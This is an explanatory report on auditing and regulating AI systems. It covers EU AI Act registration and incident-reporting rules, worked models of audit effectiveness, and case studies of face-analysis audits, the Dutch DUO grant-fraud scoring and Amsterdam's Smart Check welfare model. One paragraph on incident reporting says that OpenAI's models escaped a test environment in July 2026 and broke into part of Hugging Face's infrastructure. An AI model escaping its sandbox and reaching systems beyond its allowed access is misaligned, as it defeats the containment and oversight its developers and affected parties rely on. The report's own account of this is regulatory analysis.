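The European Commission's *Article 49* requires developers to register high-risk systems in the listed areas before selling them, and public bodies to register their use of them. Private companies do not have to register their use. Someone rejected by the fictional council could find both the program and the council's entry in the register, but someone rejected by a supermarket that used the same program would find only the program, with nothing to show that the supermarket had bought it.

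The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. The developer describes the system's purpose, its inputs and how it works, and attaches the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. A public body adds summaries of its rights and data protection assessments. The law requires these summaries, whereas Dutch organisations often leave similar fields empty in their national register. No field is specifically for error rates by group, although the instructions may include them.

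Police and immigration systems go in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Public bodies' entries in that section omit impact assessment summaries, so even regulators will have to look for them elsewhere. AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, goes in national registers.

A developer may also decide that its system falls within a listed area but is not risky enough to count as high-risk. It must still register the system and state which legal exemption it relies on, though the Omnibus cut two of the nine fields from these entries. Employers in New York can make a similar decision without telling anyone. In Europe, a journalist could at least list the companies that claimed an exemption, and a regulator could ask for their reasoning.

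The registration article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply to the listed areas until 2 December 2027, so the duty to register probably has no practical effect before then.

### Incidents and changes

Once a high-risk system is on sale, its developer must monitor it under a written plan. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must tell the regulator as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule, *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The first report may be incomplete, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The developer must then investigate, and under the Commission's draft guidance it may not change the system in ways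 that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities. Regulators can order measures, including a recall, within seven days.

Incident reporting works well for sudden failures that somebody notices, such as a robot injuring a worker. It works less well for the fictional hiring tool, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. A pattern across applicants appears when somebody collects complaints or compares results by group, so monitoring has to include both.

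The most capable AI models come under separate rules, which were tested in July 2026 when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told European regulators. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and how they changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk. These are good questions for a review, but the companies will be assessing their own conduct.

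A substantial modification to a high-risk system also requires a new conformity assessment, unless the system continues to learn in use and the developer planned and documented the change beforehand. A certificate from a notified body states any conditions on its validity. Both rules help address outdated audit findings, but only if somebody notices that the system has changed.

### A sum with invented numbers

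A simple model with invented numbers shows why the handovers matter. Suppose harmful systems contain 1,000 faults, spread evenly among them. Auditors examine half of the systems, which contain 500 faults, and find 60% of those, or 300. They report 80% of the faults they find, or 240, to someone with the power to act, and developers repair half of those. This removes 120 faults, or 12% of the original 1,000.

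| Change to the model | Faults removed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Auditors find every fault in the systems they examine | 20% |
| Auditors report every fault they find to someone with power | 15% |
| Auditors examine every system | 24% |
| Developers repair every fault reported to someone with power | 24% |
| All four rates rise by 10 percentage points | 23% |

Even perfect auditors would leave 80% of the faults in place, because half of the systems never reach them and half of the reported faults go unrepaired. A modest improvement at every step would fix more faults than perfect detection alone. If only one step can improve, the best choice is the one with the lowest rate. If any step has a rate of zero, no faults are fixed, however good the other steps are, as in Sweden, where the missing step was repair.

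The model leaves out deterrence. Suppose developers repair 20% of faults before an audit because they expect one. That removes 200 of the 1,000 faults, and the audits then remove 12% of the remaining 800, or 96. The total rises to nearly 30%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the early repairs. Counting only the faults that auditors find would therefore undervalue a good system. But audits can also encourage concealment. If companies hid enough evidence to halve the share of faults that auditors find, the original 12% would fall to 6%.

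The result also changes when the same companies fail at several steps. Suppose half of the faults belong to cooperative companies, which have 80% of their systems audited and repair 80% of the faults reported to someone with power. The other half belong to reluctant companies, for which both rates are 20%. Both rates still average one half. The overall share of faults removed rises to 16%, but it is 31% at the cooperative companies and only 2% at the reluctant ones. If the reluctant companies cause nine-tenths of the harm, and each company's harm falls in line with its faults, the arrangement prevents about 5% of the total harm.

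New York's law may have worked this way, since employers could decide that it did not apply to them. That is another reason for inspectors to look beyond the companies that publish audits.

### What gives a finding force

A regulator can force a company to fix a problem. In Europe, national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office covers most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union has given the AI Office the power to enter premises, copy records, appoint outside auditors and order access to a system. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. METR had none of these powers when Anthropic dropped part of its review.

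Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a developer's documentation through the regulator if they need it for their work. This could help someone who suspects discrimination but cannot get the records themselves. The help depends on the regulator passing requests on promptly, and the law sets no fixed deadline.

Buyers have the most influence before they sign. The fictional council could refuse to buy unless the contract guaranteed results broken down by group, access for its auditor, notice of updates and a right to end the contract if an audit went badly. A small council may not be able to impose such terms on a large supplier, but a group of councils buying together might. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of frontier developers in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence.

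An audit can pay for itself by lowering a company's insurance premium. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a €2 million claim against the hiring company. Its expected loss is €100,000 a year, and it has to charge more than that. If an audit persuades the insurer that the chance is only 2%, the expected loss falls to €40,000. The insurer can then offer a discount of up to €60,000, enough to cover an audit costing €30,000.

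The calculation works only for harms that lead to claims. If rejected applicants never find out that the program was unfair, the insurer will see no losses and have no reason to reward fairness. Policies may also exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that insurers had asked for permission to exclude AI risks, and they urged governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also recommend that governments insist on explicit cover when buying from frontier developers.

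Liability makes known faults expensive for a company, and an auditor's written warning makes it harder for the company to claim in court that it did not know about a problem. Some companies therefore prefer not to look for problems, as auditors said in the survey described earlier. A legal duty to audit makes that harder, and so would a rule that lets a court assume an obvious test would have revealed a problem if the company failed to run it.

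None of this necessarily helps the people already harmed. Repairing the hiring tool in November does not help someone it rejected in March. Redress would mean using the logs to find those applicants, telling them what happened, having a person reconsider their applications, and compensating them if the job is gone. Stopping a system prevents further harm but can also remove the reason to find out who is owed redress, as it did when Sweden's data protection authority closed its inquiry.

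Each upheld complaint is also evidence of a fault that the documents, the committee and the audit all missed, and the developer can test for that fault in the next round. A company that settles complaints one by one under confidentiality agreements may compensate people fairly but still prevent anyone else from learning of the fault.

### Do more layers make everyone careless?

Each participant in a long chain of checks may rely on the others to find problems. The developer expects the auditor to catch mistakes, the auditor trusts the developer's records, the committee trusts the auditor, and the public assumes that somebody has tested any system listed in an official register.

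Another example with invented numbers shows how much damage this could do. A careful developer working alone finds 60 of every 100 faults. An equally careful auditor who searches independently would bring the total to about 84. But if each relaxes because of the other, each might find only 40. They would then find about 64 between them if their searches were still independent, barely more than the careful developer alone. If the auditor only reran the developer's tests, they would find the same 40, fewer than the developer would have found without an auditor.

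This objection applies to the European rules. For the hiring tool, the developer writes the documentation, assesses it, declares that the system complies and enters it in the database. All four steps depend on the word of one company, although a member of the public might take them for four separate checks. The council's rights assessment adds another viewpoint, but the council will have to get much of its information from the developer. The concern extends to the most capable models. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

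The objection is much weaker when each layer gathers its own evidence. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when they knew someone else might repeat their measurements. The fictional council's complaints revealed a fault the developer and auditor had both missed, because rejected applicants knew something that neither did. An extra committee that read the same audit report would probably not have found it.

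Anyone adding an audit, committee, document or register should ask what new evidence it will provide. It also helps if each participant states what it checked and what it took on trust. An auditor might write that it tested 5,000 new applications but accepted the company's description of the training data. The ethics committee would then know that the auditor had not checked this description, and could ask for the datasheet before voting.

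## Does assurance reduce harm?

Governments and companies adopt documents, committees, registers and audits to protect people from bad AI systems. It is hard to tell whether these work, partly because four outcomes are easy to confuse: a document exists, someone finds a fault, the organisation changes the system, and fewer people suffer harm. None of these guarantees the next. For example, Sweden's inspectorate found a fault in the benefits agency's model in 2018, but the agency kept using the model for seven more years.

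### Four outcomes and how to measure them

| Outcome | What a researcher needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A count across a known set of systems | Blank templates |
| Someone finds a fault | Systems with known faults, or a second examiner who repeats the check | Faults that everyone misses |
| The organisation changes the system | Tests before and after, on audited systems and on similar ones that nobody audited | Improvement across the whole industry |
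| Fewer people suffer harm | Records of what happened to people, with a comparison group created by random choice or a staged introduction | Other events at the same time |

Most research on AI assurance covers the first two outcomes. The surveys of Hugging Face counted documents, and Boyd's experiment tested whether a datasheet helped engineers notice a problem. New York's law has produced more than a hundred published audits, but nobody has measured whether job applicants fare better. The Gujarat researchers went further than nearly all of this work by measuring the pollution itself, though not its effects on health.

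Complaints are a poor measure of harm because assurance can change how many people complain. Suppose a city wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year and 10 of them complain. The city then improves the system, which cuts wrongful rejections to 500, and adds a complaints link to every letter. If 20 people now complain, complaints have doubled even though harm has halved. Researchers need a measure that does not depend on the assurance process, such as the share of wrong decisions in a random sample reviewed each year.

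### A public audit of face-analysis software

The best-known evidence that an audit can change a commercial AI system concerns the gender-guessing software that Gebru and colleagues cited in their datasheet proposal. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people. They sent the results to the companies that December and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

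In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
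| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

In 2018 every product did worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon's made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified nearly one darker-skinned woman in three.

The audit probably led to much of the improvement. All three named companies released new versions within about six months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when releasing theirs. Error rates for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they could not have trained their products on them.

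The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit, so the selection wasn't random. A better study would have tested all five companies in 2017 and published the names of only some.

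A company's own retest can also produce a different result from an independent audit. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Lower error on this test of guessing gender does not show that the software harmed fewer people, because police mostly want it to recognise faces, which is a different task. NIST later examined 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Police may also use a more accurate product more often, so the number of people wrongly stopped could rise even as the error rate falls.

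Fixing a problem found by an audit can also cause harm. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected photographs of faces from the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to let anyone use their photographs to train face recognition. In June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Those decisions probably affected the public more than the lower error rates did, but the audit was only one of several pressures behind them.

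### Which audits get results

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a much broader survey that Raji also helped to write, collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by what they examined. Product audits test a particular system, model or algorithm, and data audits examine datasets. Ecosystem audits study the people and institutions around a system, for example through workshops with families affected by child welfare algorithms. The remaining papers discuss auditing itself.

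They then compared academic work with audits by other kinds of organisation, looking for any documented consequence.

| Who did the audit | Examples of what followed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Hospitals stopped using a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients; Facebook had to stop using an advertising tool for housing |
| Campaign groups | A court blocked algorithmic benefit cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
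| Lawyers acting for affected people | The British government dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applications |
| Regulators | TikTok received a £12.7 million fine over its use of children's data |
| Academics | Usually unclear, with some repaired products and withdrawn datasets |
| Consultancies hired by the company | Usually unclear or undisclosed |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that journalists had the most impact. Auditors tended to achieve more when they named a target and made a specific demand, as in the face-analysis audit. Academics who audited products often did neither, and only 14% of their abstracts mentioned accountability. It seemed to matter less whether the company had hired the auditor or whether the audit took place before or after release.

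These comparisons do not show how often each kind of audit succeeds. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field. News organisations also publicise the changes they bring about. Consultancies keep their clients' affairs confidential, so a consultant who persuaded several clients to withdraw bad products would appear in the survey to have had no clear impact. The survey does show that outsiders without formal power have sometimes got harmful systems stopped.

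### Dutch students and their grants

Journalists also stopped a Dutch system that had discriminated against students for 11 years. Auditors then helped establish what the government owed those students.

Students in the Netherlands can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) gave everyone who received this grant a risk score. The score came from a simple points system, without machine learning, and was based only on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Staff used the scores to decide whom to investigate, and a contractor visited those students' homes. If DUO concluded that a student lived somewhere else, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

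The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the model immediately after an investigation by the news organisations NOS op 3 and Investico in June 2023. DUO then began choosing students at random. The ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

*Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that the points system rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for home visits six times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately, and suggested that instructions such as skipping student residences might have contributed. Replacing only the points system would therefore have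 left much of the problem in place.

The agency could have found some of this much earlier. It had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. Algorithm Audit analysed those samples and found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. PwC concluded that the ministry and DUO had failed to evaluate the selection process properly or to act on earlier warnings.

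| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised |
| October 2024 | A court annulled one student's penalty because discriminatory selection had tainted the evidence |
| November 2024 | The government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012, for about 10,000 students |
| February 2025 | The ministry said it would pay about €200,000 to a first few dozen students |
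| September 2025 | DUO began the main round of repayments, which it expects to finish in 2028 |
| April 2026 | The government announced additional damages, with the last cases due to close in 2030 |

The audits made it easier to compensate people whose cases had closed years before. Dutch law allows someone to reopen a closed case if new facts emerge, and the minister thought the discrimination PwC and Algorithm Audit had uncovered would qualify. The government then decided to reverse the penalties without waiting for each student to apply. It accepted that some people who had cheated would also get their money back, because the evidence against them was unlawful too.

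Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out the damages. About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500 each. About 10,000 who were penalised will be offered €2,000 each plus interest, or they can ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Up to 4,000 more had visits during trials between 2009 and 2012, but DUO has no accurate list of them, so they must come forward.

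Reversing the penalties will cost about €61 million and the damages about €80 million. Roughly €54 million of that €141 million is for administration. This attempt at redress is unusually full but slow. Someone who repaid a grant in 2013 may wait 15 years to get the money back. Many former students have told the government that the penalties affected their mental health.

DUO still wants a new risk model. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026), the agency is preparing a secure environment for testing one but lacks enough clean, reliable data from past checks. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination recommended ending this kind of profiling. The random checks DUO has used since 2023 should gradually supply better data, and in the meantime they remove one source of unequal treatment.

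Algorithm Audit needed figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, which many auditors cannot get. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, therefore tested a method that doesn't need such data. A program sorted students into clusters to find the one that DUO most often rated as high risk. Students in that cluster tended to be in vocational education and live near their parents, which matched the disadvantage the first audit had found. But DUO's points system gave extra points for those characteristics, and an auditor would still need to know that students with a migration background were more likely to have them.

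### Amsterdam tries to do everything properly

DUO's system ran for years with little scrutiny, but Amsterdam's welfare department used nearly every part of the assurance process before it let a model influence ordinary decisions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, follows the model, called Smart Check, from its design to its cancellation.

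When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to replace the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

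The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

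The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the project in autumn 2021 and advised the city to stop it in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and infringed their rights. The city removed age and some other inputs in response to the council's concerns, but continued the project.

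### The bias that changed direction

The city first ran Smart Check on about 11 months of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. The test had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
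|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone in the group whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of everyone in the group whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing wrong whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of those it flagged who had nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model produced worse results for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but worse results for Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. On that measure, people with non-Western nationalities fared worst, with a rate nearly twice that of people with Western nationalities.

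The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had a different bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

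Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts. He told the journalists that the city had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on a project that was a bad idea to begin with.

In spring and summer 2023, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had expected and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real errors. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than other applicants.

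The training data was one likely cause of the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases in it had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold could have reduced the number flagged. Lighthouse Reports found the change in bias harder to explain.

Part of the gap may have been due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, against 80 men. Even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

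This may help explain why the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account of the pilot. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because they published the underlying totals, though the city had to run their tests for them and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

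In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the project. The team had wanted about another year to improve it.

### Did the checks work in Amsterdam?

There is a good case that they did. The city had decided in advance what would count as unfair, tested for it and accepted an unwelcome result. It gave journalists the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. It estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than 0.5% of what the Dutch government expects to spend on redress for DUO's students. The comparison is rough because the national system was much bigger, but finding a fault in a pilot is clearly cheaper than finding it 11 years later.

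Critics reply that the city could have stopped 20 months earlier, when the Participation Council told it to. Deloitte and the data protection bodies had given their approval without finding that the model would fail, and the pilot revealed this only after real applicants had been exposed to it. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, wondered whether the city would have done more good by spending the money on hiring people to talk to residents.

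Whether a city should score welfare applicants at all is a political question, and the critics are right that councillors could have debated it before anyone wrote code. The Participation Council objected to the whole idea, and its objection would have stood even if the pilot had gone perfectly. But only the pilot could show that this model was no better than the people it was meant to replace.

It is also unclear whether cancelling the model reduced harm. The city went back to caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch citizens, according to its own analysis. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. To know whether applicants are better off, the city would have to keep testing its caseworkers as carefully as it tested the model.

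Smart Check's entry in the national register, last changed in September 2025, contains no results from the pilot. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected, including that it would treat groups more equally and judge applications better than staff. Another city that relied on the entry might conclude that Amsterdam had built a successful model and stopped using it for reasons other than its results.

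### A warning from restaurant inspections

Researchers can reach the wrong conclusion even when they measure harm directly. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20% compared with the rest of California. Supporters of disclosure often cited the study because it seemed to show that publishing a simple result could protect people's health.

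In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors re-examined the effect with more data and found that it disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. As the outbreak faded, illness fell both in Los Angeles and in nearby counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants.

For example, suppose admissions in Los Angeles fall from 100 to 80 while the average elsewhere in the state stays at 100. The grades appear to have prevented 20 admissions. But if admissions in a neighbouring county with the same outbreak also fall from 100 to 80, the grades have probably prevented none.

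Governments tend to introduce audits and registers after a scandal, when the number of known victims is unusually high. That number may fall the following year whatever the government does, so researchers could easily credit the new measures with a fall they didn't cause. A city that adopts a register after wrongly accusing thousands of people should compare itself with cities that had similar problems and no register, instead of with its own worst year.

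Restaurant grades also had an advantage that most AI registers lack, because diners who see a bad grade can eat somewhere else. A welfare applicant cannot choose another city's fraud model, so disclosure about public services has to work through journalists, courts, elected representatives or officials who fear embarrassment, and any of these may fail to respond.

### Testing the parts together

None of the studies described here measured how much an organisation reduces harm by using documents, committees, registers and audits together. Amsterdam had nearly all of them, but a single city cannot show what would have happened if one had been missing. The pilot seems to have been decisive, but the city might have ignored its results if councillors, journalists and the Participation Council had not been watching.

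A proper test would randomly assign willing cities that already use similar fraud models to four groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would get an independent audit, the third would have to notify applicants about the model and how to challenge it, and the fourth would do both. If the audit alone cuts wrongful investigations from 10% of applicants to 9%, notification alone leaves the rate at 10%, and the two together cut it to 8%, then each measure makes the other more useful.

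Such a study would have to be much larger than Smart Check's pilot, which covered fewer than 1,600 applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 applicants in each of four groups, or nearly 13,000 in total. In practice they would need more, because applicants in the same city share the same staff and local rules. They would need still more to measure how far the two parts reinforce each other.

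Researchers would also have to check a random sample of applicants whom nobody suspects, and a home visit to an innocent person is itself a harm. DUO has tried a gentler method, asking randomly chosen students to send in proof of address, such as a rental contract. Most of those who responded to its evaluation approved of the approach. The agency plans to introduce a new system of checks during the 2026–27 academic year. If it did so region by region, in random order, it could find out whether students are treated better under the new checks than under the old ones.
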